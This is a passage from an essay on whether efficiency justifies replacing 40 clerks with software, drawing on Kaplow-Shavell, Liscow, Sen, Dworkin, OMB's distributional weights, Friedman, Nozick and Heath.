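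DeMartino objects that some harms are beyond repair. Economists who treat every loss as something later gains can offset have to assume that enough of one good always makes up for the loss of another. That assumption fails for people who would not give up a home or a community for any amount of money. It also fails for people who die, and DeMartino counts increased mortality among the harms of some of the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. Most dismissals do not cause irreparable harm, but some may, for instance when a town loses its main employer.

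Hicks's argument depends on consistency, because if every group can block the changes that hurt it, nobody gains from changes that hurt others. It therefore supports a general policy of efficiency over case-by-case judgement. It also suggests making exceptions when the same people keep losing, or when people lose something that later gains can't replace.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School think that society may redistribute as much as it likes, but should do so through taxes and benefits and keep nearly all other laws efficient. They define legal rules, in a phrase that Liscow quotes, as "rules other than those that define the income tax and welfare system", so their argument covers dismissal law, minimum wages and limits on working hours.

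Some of their reasons are practical. The income tax reaches everyone and depends on income. By contrast, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) point out in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* that many legal rules affect only the few people who end up in disputes, and that both plaintiffs and defendants include rich and poor. Prices may also adjust. If the law entitles every clerk to a year's pay on dismissal, employers may offer lower salaries, leaving clerks as a group about as well off as before.

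Their main argument is the "double distortion", which they illustrate with yachts that collide with the boats of poor fishermen. The following figures are invented. A collision does $50,000 of damage to a fishing boat, and each yacht owner has a 20% chance of causing one in a given year. A lookout would cost $6,000 a year and reduce the chance to 10%, which prevents only $5,000 of expected damage, so the lookout isn't worth the money. If courts make owners pay for exactly the harm they do, hiring a lookout would reduce an owner's expected payments by only $5,000, so owners don't hire one.

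Suppose the courts want to help the fishermen and add a tenth of the owner's annual income to every award. An owner who earns $200,000 would pay $70,000 for a collision. The lookout now saves the owner $7,000 a year in expected damages, so the owner hires one, and society spends $6,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm. Even with the lookout there is a 10% chance of a collision, so the owner can expect to pay the fishermen $2,000 a year more than the harm done to them, or 1% of the owner's income. An owner who earns another $10,000 can expect to pay another $100, as with a 1% income tax.

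| Per yacht owner, per year | 1% income tax, paid to fishermen | Damages that rise with income |
|---|---|---|
| Fishermen's gain | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Owner's loss | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Waste on the lookout | $0 | $1,000 |
| Owner's cost of earning another $10,000 | $100 | $100 |

Taxes discourage work, and people who favour redistributive legal rules often raise this as an objection to them. But a legal rule that takes the same money from the same people discourages work just as much, as the last row shows, and it creates additional waste. Anyone who cares about the fishermen should prefer the tax, because it leaves them equally well off and the owners better off.

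Kaplow and Shavell allow for exceptions. Yachting takes a lot of time, so a legal rule that made it less attractive might lead rich people to work more, which would offset some of the harm that taxes do. But private jets save their owners time, so by the same reasoning the law should perhaps be more lenient towards them. Such adjustments help the poor only by coincidence, and a special tax on yachts would usually work better than higher damages. The argument therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of efficiency, which Kaplow and Shavell think economists can treat as a rule in practice.

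### Objections to the double distortion

Chris Sanchirico, a lawyer and economist, argues in *Deconstructing the New Efficiency Rationale* (2001) that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the second distortion arises only when a court's award depends on the income of the person who pays it. If courts award a flat $70,000 for every yacht collision, the fishermen still gain $2,000 a year per yacht and the owner still wastes $1,000 on a lookout, but an owner who earns another $10,000 pays no more in damages. The tax discourages work and the legal rule causes excessive caution, so only evidence can show which does more harm.

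The objection is right about most real laws, which seldom mention the parties' incomes, but it is slightly overstated. People buy yachts with what they earn, so if owning one becomes more expensive, earning the money for it becomes less attractive, even if no court ever asks about anyone's income. How much this matters depends on how closely the burden of a rule follows income. It may do so closely for yachts, but it doesn't for many ordinary legal disputes.

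Sanchirico also objects to counting distortions, because one may cancel another. Kaplow and Shavell agree that counting alone proves nothing, but say that in this case the waste on precautions offsets no other distortion. They and Sanchirico disagree more deeply about what redistribution is for. Sanchirico sees income as just one imperfect sign of how well off someone is, and harm suffered as another. An income tax treats two people who each earn $30,000 alike, even if one of them has just lost a $50,000 job.

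In reply, Kaplow and Shavell imagine a society of equally rich yacht owners, some of whom are clumsy. The clumsy ones cause more collisions and damage more of their own property, so they are worse off than their neighbours. By Sanchirico's logic, the courts should reduce the damages they pay. The example shows that his argument is not specifically about the poor, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and there is better reason for the law to help dismissed clerks than clumsy millionaires.

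Liscow compares the cost of redistributing through legal rules with the cost of doing so through taxes. The most-cited estimate implies that about a third of each additional dollar of tax is lost, mainly because people work and invest less. If a legal rule wastes less than a third of what it transfers, it is the cheaper way to help the poor. With the flat award of $70,000, the rule wastes $1,000 to transfer $2,000, or half, so the tax is better. If the lookout cost $5,500, the waste would be $500, or a quarter, and the legal rule would be better. But the one-third figure is an average of estimates that range from 17 to 56 cents lost per dollar. The legal rule would be better in both cases if the loss were 56 cents, and worse in both if it were 17.

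Some transfers can be made without waste. Liscow gives the example of smoke from rich people's factories harming poor neighbours. Suppose a $2m filter would prevent $5m of harm, and preventing the last $1m of harm would cost another $3m. If the law holds the factory liable only for negligence, the factory installs the filter and the neighbours bear the remaining $1m. If the law holds it liable for all harm, the factory still installs only the filter, but pays the neighbours $1m. The amount of smoke is the same under both rules, and neither rule depends on anyone's income. A legislature that chooses full liability therefore redistributes $1m without either of Kaplow and Shavell's distortions.

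Compensation for the clerks works the same way, as long as it costs the firm less than the software saves. But severance pay only partly meets Liscow's conditions for such transfers. The two groups must really differ in income, and the people meant to bear the cost must actually bear it. Employers who expect to owe severance may hire fewer clerks or pay them less. The case for severance is stronger when the money arrives quickly and people adjust slowly, as when a law suddenly covers staff whom firms hired years ago, but a legislature can't surprise employers like that very often.

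The most serious objection may be practical. Scott Shapiro and Edward McClennen, whom Sanchirico quotes, say that the argument for leaving redistribution to taxes presupposes "a rather aggressive form of wealth redistribution" by other parts of the state. They think the argument belongs to ideal theory unless politics changes radically. Kaplow and Shavell compare a legal rule with a tax that could replace it, so they do not show that abolishing the rule is an improvement if no tax replaces it. If a government repeals severance pay because benefits would be more efficient, but then doesn't increase benefits, it has followed only half of their advice and dismissed workers are worse off.

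A legislature unwilling to tax the rich may often refuse to pass new redistributive legal rules too, but many labour laws already exist, and repealing one is easier than agreeing on the tax that should replace it. The double-distortion argument is therefore a good reason to exchange such a law for better benefits, but not to repeal it on a promise of benefits later.

### Who has to prove what

The economist John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, stated the burden-of-proof argument on a Cato Institute podcast in July 2026. He was responding to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), in which prominent economists urged policymakers to prepare for AI. Cochrane asked "where's the market failure?" and complained that the signatories had forgotten their discipline's framework, which presumes that markets work. Under that framework, anyone who wants to regulate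 should first document a market failure, then show how the regulation would fix it, and preferably also consider how regulation might fail.

Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* puts a similar burden of proof on people who want the state to reallocate resources. If they say that negotiating costs prevent a private deal, they also have to show why those costs don't obstruct the state.

A determined critic will nearly always find some market failure, because no real market meets the strict conditions of the first welfare theorem. It is harder to show that regulation would do better. Cochrane's examples of regulators who did worse include the protection of taxi firms against Uber, Europe's rejection of genetically modified food and the halt to nuclear power. But his presumption in favour of markets can be overcome. When the interviewer mentioned the government's advance orders for mRNA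 vaccines, Cochrane called them a great example of successful steering, and he also thinks the state has done well with some basic research.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side that bears it then loses. Cochrane says that nobody knows what AI will do to jobs and that governments can react if problems appear. This is reasonable where a late reaction still helps. Little is lost by waiting if dismissed workers find similar jobs within months, but if early dismissals cause the irreparable kind of harm that DeMartino describes, a government that waits for proof will act too late to help some people.

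Cochrane doesn't say that anyone should compensate the losers. He accepts that some people will lose their jobs and some wages will fall, but he expects displaced workers to find other work and "our children and grandchildren" to be dramatically better off. This is Hicks's long run, with some of the gains going to people other than those who lost. He also opposes laws that make dismissal expensive, because employers who can't easily fire people are reluctant to hire them. The main remedy he offers is a new job, which is a good remedy for workers whose next job pays about as well as their last.

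The clerks' new jobs pay $20,000 less, but their loss doesn't count as a market failure in the economist's sense, because the firm gains more than they lose. Cochrane's test therefore excludes complaints about distribution before anyone has looked at the evidence, and he would need one of the other three arguments to justify that. A critic who accepts the test can still point to costs that fall on outsiders. If taxpayers support the clerks while they look for work, for example, the firm has ignored a cost of its decision, and the state might charge it for that support. But the charge would cover only what the taxpayers lost, and the clerks would still be $0.8m a year poorer in total.

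## Objections to efficiency as the default aim

Replacing the 40 clerks with software passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the firm gains $1.6m a year and the clerks lose $0.8m. Critics dispute almost every part of this comparison, including the assumption that a gain in dollars has any value in itself.

### Whether wealth is a value

In *Is Wealth a Value?*, Dworkin (1980) imagined a poor, sick man called Derek who owns a book that is one of his few comforts. Derek would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it in case he wants to read it one day. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Society's wealth, as Posner defined it, has gone up by $1 because the book now belongs to the person willing and able to pay more for it.

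Dworkin thought that the new situation was no better than the old one in any respect. This claim is stronger than the common complaint that justice matters more than wealth. People who make that complaint usually grant that the extra $1 counts for something, but Dworkin thought that it counts for nothing unless it brings about something else of value.

Posner favoured forced transfers only where bargaining is too expensive, so his theory does not justify every transfer a tyrant might impose. Derek and Amartya could trade, and a sale would be much better evidence of what each man wants than a tyrant's guess. But Dworkin had anticipated this reply by stipulating that the tyrant's transfer costs less than bargaining would.

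Posner eventually conceded that wealth maximisation is only a practical means to the real end, which is welfare, as Choi recounts in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*. Choi says most legal economists now defend wealth maximisation this way. A judge can't measure welfare but can often estimate what people would pay, and people with more money can usually get more of what they want.

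This answer accepts Dworkin's main point, because it treats the $0.8m surplus from the software only as evidence that people are better off overall, not as good in itself. Such evidence is useful if its errors are small or fall on different people each time. In Derek's case the error is large and easy to predict, because $2 matters far more to him than $3 does to Amartya.

### Compensation that nobody pays

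Amartya Sen argued that compensation tests are either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners from a change fully compensate the losers, the change is already a Pareto improvement, so the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the fact that they could have done so doesn't make the losers any better off.

A change can be acceptable even if the losers are not compensated. Choi gives the example of a regulation that stops a factory owner from dumping toxic waste in a lake. The owner loses money, so the regulation is not a Pareto improvement, no matter how poisonous the waste is. A government that insisted on compensating every loser would have to pay the owner to stop dumping.

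Hardly anyone thinks that polluters deserve compensation, so most people must believe that only some losers have a claim to it. Unlike the factory owner, the clerks have harmed nobody. But a bakery that loses its customers to a better bakery has harmed nobody either, and few people think the new bakery owes it anything. Whether the firm owes the clerks something depends on what it promised them, what they gave up in reliance on the job and what the law entitled them to. Comparing gains and losses doesn't establish any of these.

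The test is still useful for showing whether there is a surplus to share. If the clerks find no other work, they lose more than the firm saves, so no severance payment could leave both sides at least as well off as before, but if they find the lower-paid jobs, many payments could. Sen's dilemma therefore refutes the claim that passing the test justifies a change, but not the weaker claim that policymakers should want to know the result.

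### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, and that undoing the change can then pass it too. Suppose Ann and Ben live on bread and cheese, and both would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either. A government can support wheat farming or dairy farming.

| | Ann has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat policy | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
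| Dairy policy | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

A switch from wheat to dairy helps Ben and hurts Ann, but it passes the test because Ben could give Ann one of his cheeses. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would still have one cheese, as he did before the switch.

Suppose the government has made the switch, Ben has kept his cheeses, and somebody proposes switching back. Ann would gain a loaf and Ben would lose a cheese. If Ann gave Ben a loaf, he would have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would still have one loaf. The switch back also passes the test, which makes each policy an improvement on the other.

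Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This removes the contradiction but, as Choi accepts, makes the test less useful because it leaves more pairs of policies unranked. In the example, the test would give the government no guidance.

The reversal can arise because the value of goods depends on who has what. It is not a serious worry for small changes that leave prices and incomes much as they were. For instance, if the clerks care only about their pay, rehiring them would cost the firm $1.6m and be worth $0.8m to them, so the reverse change fails.

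### Why the existing rule tends to win

The case is different if the clerks value the job for itself. The software saves the firm $40,000 a year per clerk. Suppose a clerk with a legal right to the job would want $45,000 a year to give it up, while a clerk who has already lost the job and now earns $30,000 would pay at most $25,000 a year to get it back. The second figure is lower partly because the clerk is poorer and partly because people tend to ask more for what they have than they would pay to get it.

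If the law gives clerks a right to their jobs, keeping them is efficient because the firm can't afford to buy them out. If the law lets the firm dismiss them, dismissing them is efficient because they can't afford to pay the firm to take them back. Someone who uses efficiency to choose between these laws will therefore choose whichever is already in force.

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman objected to Posner in 1980 that wealth maximisation cannot settle who should have which rights, because it relies on prices, which depend on the rights people already have. The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy gave an extreme example, in which two people are stranded in a desert with one glass of water that would save either of them. No sum would persuade the owner to sell, so wealth maximisation leaves the glass with whoever happens to have it.

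Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf go further and call efficiency incoherent, because there is no neutral set of legal rules against which to measure it. They point out that sport-utility vehicles exist as a class in the United States mainly because of fuel-efficiency standards from the 1980s, and conclude that it makes no sense to ask what the efficient number of them is.

Choi replies that regulators do not have to evaluate everything at once. An agency deciding whether to require rollover protection in these vehicles can take their existence and all other laws as given, then estimate the costs and benefits of that one requirement. Choi also argues that Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks comparisons need no special baseline, since they only compare two complete states of the world.

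The reply works for rollover protection, which hardly changes how rich anybody is, but less well for dismissal law. There the right in dispute largely determines what the clerks can afford and what they would demand, so an analyst cannot hold it fixed. Choi is right that the Kaldor-Hicks test needs no baseline in such cases, but only because the test doesn't rank the options. Whoever has the glass of water cannot be bought out, so neither allocation improves on the other. Efficiency is therefore coherent, but it helps least with the most basic questions about who should have which rights.

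### Whether efficient rules favour the rich

Even where efficiency gives an answer, the answer may depend on who has money. In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), Liscow describes a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1m each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2m for a park and residents of a poor one would pay $500,000, although a park would add equally to well-being in both. If the city follows efficiency, it builds a park only in the rich neighbourhood.

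Critics had made this complaint since the 1970s, and Liscow worked out when it applies. He calls an efficient policy "rich-biased" if people get more from it as they become richer, and "neutral" if their income makes no difference. Policies about money are neutral, because everyone would pay exactly $1 to avoid losing $1. If smoke from a factory reduces a laundromat's profits, for example, a rich owner and a poor owner would pay the same to stop it. Most other policies are rich-biased, since there are few things the poor will pay more for than the rich will.

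Hicks's argument that efficient policies will benefit almost everyone in the long run therefore seems much more plausible for neutral policies, whose losers may be poor in one case and rich in the next, than for policies biased towards the rich, which favour the same people every time.

Counting the clerks' lost pay at $0.8m is neutral by Liscow's definition. But workers care about more than pay. Suppose three months' notice of dismissal costs an employer $4,000 per person, and a corporate lawyer would give up $10,000 of salary for it but a clerk only $1,000. An efficient law would require notice for lawyers but not for clerks, even if clerks have smaller savings and need it more.

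Choi mainly replies that Liscow considers what the government provides but not who pays for it. In 2017 the average federal income tax rate was about 4% for taxpayers in the bottom half of the income distribution and 21.5% for those in the top tenth. At those rates, someone who earns $20,000 pays $800 and someone who earns $400,000 pays $86,000, more than a hundred times as much. A park funded by these taxes could be worth fifty times as much to the rich taxpayer as to the poor one and still redistribute from rich to poor.

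This is a good answer to the claim that the poor would be better off without the park. But the city in Liscow's example also has to decide where to put it. Residents pay the same taxes wherever the park goes, so those taxes cannot justify choosing the rich neighbourhood.

A better defence of efficiency is that the poor residents would rather have the money. They value the park at $500,000, so a city that wants to spend $1m on them would help them more by giving them the cash. This is right if the city actually does so. Liscow assumes it won't, because the distributional effects of policies tend to "stick", though he acknowledges that this is an open empirical question. Choi thinks the assumption is reasonable for one policy at a time, since no legislator raises the top tax rate by 0.001% to offset an environmental rule. He finds it harder to defend on a larger scale, because all public spending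 has to be funded somehow.

Choi concedes that the point about taxes does not apply to legal rules, which need no funding, but he argues that Liscow's definition gives odd results for them. Under that definition, a law that makes arsonists pay for what they burn would be rich-biased, since the rich own more property that can burn. This objection seems unfair to Liscow, who could answer that such a law protects each dollar of property equally, just as the law on smoke protects each dollar of the laundromats' profits.

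Choi also asks why someone who wants more redistribution should care whether a policy is biased or neutral, instead of favouring whichever policy redistributes more. But the distinction matters to people who do not want to redistribute and only want to avoid making inequality worse by accident.

### Sen on distribution and rights

Pareto efficiency avoids many of these problems because it doesn't involve adding up anyone's dollars, and it is hard to see who could complain about a change that everybody wants. Sen objects that it leaves out too much, beginning with how unequal a society is. Defenders reply that Pareto efficiency was only ever a minimum. It rules out waste, and people can then use some other principle to choose among the states that remain.

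In 1970 Sen proved that even this minimum can conflict with individual rights. In his example, a prude and a lewd man disagree about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which at most one of them can read.

| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

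Suppose a prude and a lewd man each have the right to decide whether to read a certain book. The prude would hate to read it, but would hate even more for the lewd man to enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would like even more to see the prude forced to. The prude declines and the lewd man reads it, though both would have preferred the prude to read it instead. Respecting their rights therefore leads to a Pareto inefficient outcome.

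One reply is that the two men can sign a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book if the lewd man doesn't. Sen doubted that this solves the problem, because somebody would have to check that the prude was reading, and liberals should dislike that too. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights take certain decisions out of society's hands rather than rank outcomes. Society then chooses among the options that are left.

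Nozick's reply is more convincing, but it makes efficiency secondary. If employees have a right to private correspondence, for instance, an employer can't justify reading their messages by showing that doing so saves the employer more than the employees would pay to prevent it. Someone first has to decide which rights people have, and Pareto efficiency doesn't help with that.

### Distributional weights in American regulation

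The United States government has recently changed its policy twice on whether a dollar should count the same whoever gets it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House, publishes Circular A-4, its guidance on how agencies should compare a regulation's benefits and costs. Under the 2003 version, agencies add up gains and losses in dollars without regard to who receives or bears them, and describe the distribution separately.

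In November 2023 OMB issued a revised version. Agencies could still leave distribution out, but OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) gave them the option of weighting each group's gains and losses by its income. The weight was:

weight = (group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

The formula comes from a common assumption about how income affects well-being. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that weighting is meant to make a dollar represent the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. The exponent reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With an exponent of 1.4, a dollar counts as $1 for someone on the median income, about $2.64 for someone on half the median and about 38 cents for someone on twice the median.

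The circular applied only to regulations, so suppose a federal rule requires firms to have human clerks check certain documents, and an agency is considering repealing it. If the agency repeals it, the firm will replace its 40 clerks. Suppose also that the clerks start on the median income and that the firm's owners, who keep the whole saving, earn twice the median. The owners' $1.6m gain then counts as about $0.61m, less than the clerks' loss of $0.8m, so repeal fails the weighted test.

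| Per year | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks keep their jobs | $0 | $0 |
| Software, no compensation | +$0.8m | −$0.19m |
| Software, firm pays each clerk $20,000 | +$0.8m | +$0.30m |

The best option under the weights is therefore to allow the software and make the firm pay the clerks. With weights, this payment no longer cancels out, which is why the 2023 circular required agencies that used weights to count both sides of every transfer.

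The weighted loss is, if anything, too low. It uses a single weight for every dollar of a clerk's $20,000 pay cut, but the last dollar hurts more than the first because the clerk is poorer by then. Using the formula to weight each dollar separately raises the clerks' total loss from $0.8m to about $1.13m.

The result also depends on who gains. Atkinson argued that competition passes most such savings on to customers. If a fifth of the saving goes to customers on the median income, the gain counts as just over $0.8m and repeal narrowly passes. An agency would therefore need to know who ultimately benefits as well as who gains at first, and that information is often poor. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the modelling and data problems that the 2023 guidance raised.

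Agencies were already departing from willingness to pay when they valued regulations that save lives. They use a single figure, typically between $10m and $12m per life in 2022 dollars, whatever the income of the people at risk. Rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid the same small risk of death, so strictly applying willingness to pay would put a higher value on protecting the rich. In valuing lives, agencies thus avoid the bias that Liscow describes. They would have to be careful about adding income weights as well, because the death of someone on half the median income would then count about seven times as much as that of someone on twice the median.

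The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). In April, OMB also restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94, a companion circular on federal programmes (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). Cordes (2026), one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, describes the revised Circular A-4 as rescinded, and the 2003 approach is again official.

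People still dispute how widely the White House's requirement should apply. In November 2026 Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued that tax and benefit rules should be exempt, in an essay that Speck (2026) excerpts in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*. An unweighted analysis counts a pure transfer as neither a gain nor a loss, so it is little help in deciding who should receive a benefit.

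### Who should choose the exponent

The conclusion about the clerks depends on the exponent. In the table, the owners are again assumed to earn twice the median income and keep the whole saving, and the clerks' loss is assumed to count as $0.8m.

| Exponent | Owners' $1.6m counts as | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.60m | +$0.80m |
| 0.5 | $1.13m | +$0.33m |
| 1 | $0.80m | $0 |
| 1.4 | $0.61m | −$0.19m |
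| 2 | $0.40m | −$0.40m |

Some supporters of weights regard the exponent as a matter of fact. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, said in its comments on the circular that much cost-benefit analysis has "a clear empirical flaw" because it doesn't allow for the declining value of extra income. Economists can estimate how quickly that value declines by looking at how people save, buy insurance or rate their satisfaction with life.

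But these methods mostly show how one person values money at different levels of income. To compare a clerk with a shareholder, an analyst also has to assume that the two would get the same benefit from the same income. That assumption is reasonable, and probably closer to the truth than supposing that a dollar matters equally to both, but no study of insurance purchases can prove it. Hicks wanted economists to avoid this kind of comparison between people.

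Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects to OMB deciding on society's behalf how to weight costs and benefits by income. Viscusi had already advised OMB to abandon the weights when peer reviewing its draft guidance. The objection has some force, because unelected officials chose a number that could decide whether a regulation passes. But officials also chose the unweighted analysis, which uses the same formula with an exponent of zero. Using that exponent means treating $100 as equally valuable to a millionaire and a cleaner, which few people believe.

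Defenders of the unweighted approach can answer that an exponent of zero reflects a division of labour, in which regulators pursue efficiency and the tax system redistributes, rather than an estimate of how much money matters to people. This is the double-distortion argument. They can add that the weights would approve some very wasteful regulations. With an exponent of 1.4, a rule that takes $1 from someone on twice the median income and delivers only 40 cents to someone on the median passes the test. A tax that loses a third of what it transfers would deliver about 67 cents. This comparison is a strong argument against weights if Congress would otherwise raise the tax, but a weak one if it would do nothing.

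*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) proposes a compromise in which analysts would use weights to reflect how extra money matters less to richer people, but not to express a view about how equally society should distribute well-being. That would keep a belief in equality from inflating the exponent, but the exponent would still be controversial because estimates vary and a small difference can change the result.

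Congress has the best claim to choose the exponent, because it also sets taxes and benefits and can consider all of them together. An exponent fixed by statute would also be harder to remove than one that a president can revoke by order. If Congress doesn't act, agencies could at least report the exponent at which a regulation stops being worthwhile. The 2023 circular recommended similar break-even calculations for other uncertain quantities. In the clerks' case the break-even exponent is 1, which means that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. An official who wanted to allow the software without compensation would have to argue that a dollar is worth more than half as much to that person, or that enough of the saving would reach people no richer than the clerks.

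## Whether market permission is a moral licence

A manager who says that "the market allows" a dismissal usually means that it is lawful and profitable. Lawful and profitable conduct can still be wrong, so anyone who treats market permission as a moral licence needs a further reason why managers may do whatever is lawful and profitable.

### What managers owe to owners

The best-known reason comes from Friedman's (1970) newspaper essay *A Friedman doctrine*. He argued that a corporate executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. He said that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending shareholders' money if profits fall and customers' money if prices rise. Friedman compared this to taxation by someone nobody elected, and doubted that running a company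 teaches anyone how to fight inflation or poverty. He said that people who thought such problems too urgent to leave to politics had failed to persuade a majority and were trying to get their way undemocratically.

Suppose managers keep the 40 clerks out of kindness even though software could do the work. The shareholders forgo $1.6m a year so that the clerks can be $0.8m better off, and no legislature has approved the transfer.

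This is a good argument against executives who are generous with other people's money, but it does not show that owners may do as they like. Friedman said that a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending his own money, and he did not object to that. A proprietor who dismisses the clerks therefore can't say that duty required it.

Shareholders also cannot give executives a permission that they do not have themselves. In a review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), by the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath, Brennan compares managers to lawyers, who may not dump toxins in the ocean to keep a client out of jail. Managers must first meet the duties everyone has, and Brennan objects that Heath's theory does not explain what those duties are. Without that explanation, the comparison with taxation assumes what is in dispute. If the firm promised the clerks secure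 jobs and owes them something for breaking its word, paying them is no more a tax on shareholders than paying a supplier is.

Friedman did not think that legality was enough. In his essay, he tells executives to follow the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". In his closing sentence, he requires only "open and free competition without deception or fraud". The two versions differ in practice, since custom may condemn conduct that deceives nobody, such as dismissing a clerk a week before she qualifies for a pension. He did not explain how to identify ethical custom, but under the first version, a manager needs to know what people regard as acceptable as well as what the law permits.

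### Free exchange between owners

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defends markets on the basis of entitlement, not profit or efficiency. In his view, people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, either by taking something unowned without wronging others or by receiving it from someone entitled to it. He considers any distribution that results from these steps just, however unequal.

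Nozick asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. The fans chose to pay him, and everyone else still has their fair share, so it is hard to say who has been wronged.

On this view, the firm owns its money and the clerks own their labour, and neither side has to continue the exchange once their contract ends. A clerk who leaves for a better job doesn't have to prove that leaving is efficient, so a firm that stops employing her doesn't have to prove that its decision is efficient either. Nozick also denied that bad alternatives make a choice involuntary. By his reasoning, a clerk who must choose between a $30,000 job and no job still chooses freely if everyone else has acted within their rights. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had disputed this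 claim decades earlier, arguing that property law is itself coercive.

Few firms can be sure of meeting Nozick's conditions, because his theory requires society to correct past injustices in how people came to own things. He suggested that a rough way to do this might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which could require substantial redistribution.

Even where a firm's holdings are just, Nozick's theory is mainly about when others may use force. People often have a right to do things they ought not to do. A man may have a right to ignore a friend who supported him through an illness, but the friend can still call him ungrateful. If Nozick is correct, the state should not stop a firm from dismissing loyal staff by text message, but customers and colleagues may still think it behaved badly and take their business or labour elsewhere.

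### "A rival would do it anyway"

People who feel uneasy about a lawful practice often say that refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical weapons, but if he turns down a job developing them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Some people think George should accept, while others think that what he does himself matters independently of the overall outcome.

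Mass dismissals rarely fit the example. A rival that buys the software dismisses its own clerks. Clerks at another firm are in danger only if the rival then undercuts their employer enough to threaten its business, and large differences in productivity between surviving firms suggest that many can withstand such undercutting for years.

Competition sometimes forces a firm to follow its rivals, but even then the firm may have some choice in how it does so. The table continues the earlier example of two firms that made $3.0m and $1.0m a year before their rivals bought the software and cut prices.

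| Annual profit after rivals cut prices | Highly profitable firm | Less profitable firm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the clerks | $1.4m | −$0.6m |
| Buys the software and pays each clerk $20,000 a year | $2.2m | $0.2m |
| Buys the software and pays the clerks nothing | $3.0m | $1.0m |

Even the less profitable firm, which cannot survive without the software, can afford to make up the clerks' lost pay. Its managers may have good reasons not to, such as needing the money for investment, but they cannot say they had no choice.

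Brennan raises a harder case, in which most firms in an industry already lobby for unfair privileges and any that doesn't will go bankrupt. He compares such a firm to a student who cheats in a class graded on a curve only because everybody else does, and finds it less obvious that this is wrong. According to Endörfer and Larue (2024) in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Heath holds that other people's misconduct "does not undo the obligation for everyone else", though it may sometimes excuse a firm for failing to meet that obligation.

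Heath seems right to treat this as an excuse rather than a permission, and the distinction affects how a firm should respond to regulation. A firm that would like to treat its staff better but can't afford to do so alone should welcome a law that binds its rivals too. If it lobbies against such a law, it is hard to believe that competition was what stopped it, unless the law wouldn't apply to its foreign competitors.

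### Heath's market failures approach

Heath wants to explain why business ethics differs from everyday ethics without concluding that businesses may do whatever they like. A petrol station does nothing wrong by cutting its prices to take its neighbour's customers, although deliberately depriving a neighbour of income is usually wrong. Heath compares this to sport, where nobody expects a footballer about to score to ask how he would like it if the other team did the same. People relax some ordinary moral rules during a contest because the contest produces a benefit. In markets, that benefit is efficiency, because firms that compete for profit push prices towards the level at which supply equals demand.

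This justification also limits what firms may do. A firm that earns more by cutting its costs or improving its product is competing in the way that makes competition useful. One that earns more by polluting a river or hiding a defect is exploiting a market failure, so efficiency gives it no justification. Legislators can't prevent every such practice, because they often lack information and enforcement is expensive. Heath therefore gives managers moral duties that go beyond the law, including these:

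- Minimise negative externalities.
- Compete only through price and quality.
- Reduce information asymmetries between the firm and its customers.
- Do not take advantage of shareholders who are too scattered to supervise management.
- Do not erect barriers to keep competitors out.
- Do not seek tariffs or other protection.
- Do not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections.
- Do not behave opportunistically.

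Managers who follow these rules don't have to aim at efficiency themselves. Brennan compares them to baseball players, who follow the rules of the game but have no duty to maximise fun, even though the game is staged for fun.

Heath's list explains why fraud is out of bounds when other profitable harms are not, which Friedman left unexplained. If fraud is wrong because it makes markets work badly, unpriced pollution is wrong for the same reason. Friedman could reply that fraud is wrong because it makes an exchange involuntary, but people downstream of a factory did not agree to its waste either.

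Most of the duties concern customers and competitors, so applying them to a mass dismissal takes some interpretation. Replacing the clerks is permissible, since the firm is reducing its costs. The clerks lose income, but only because demand for their work has fallen. Economists call a loss that reaches people through prices or wages a pecuniary externality. Unlike pollution, it does not make a competitive market inefficient.

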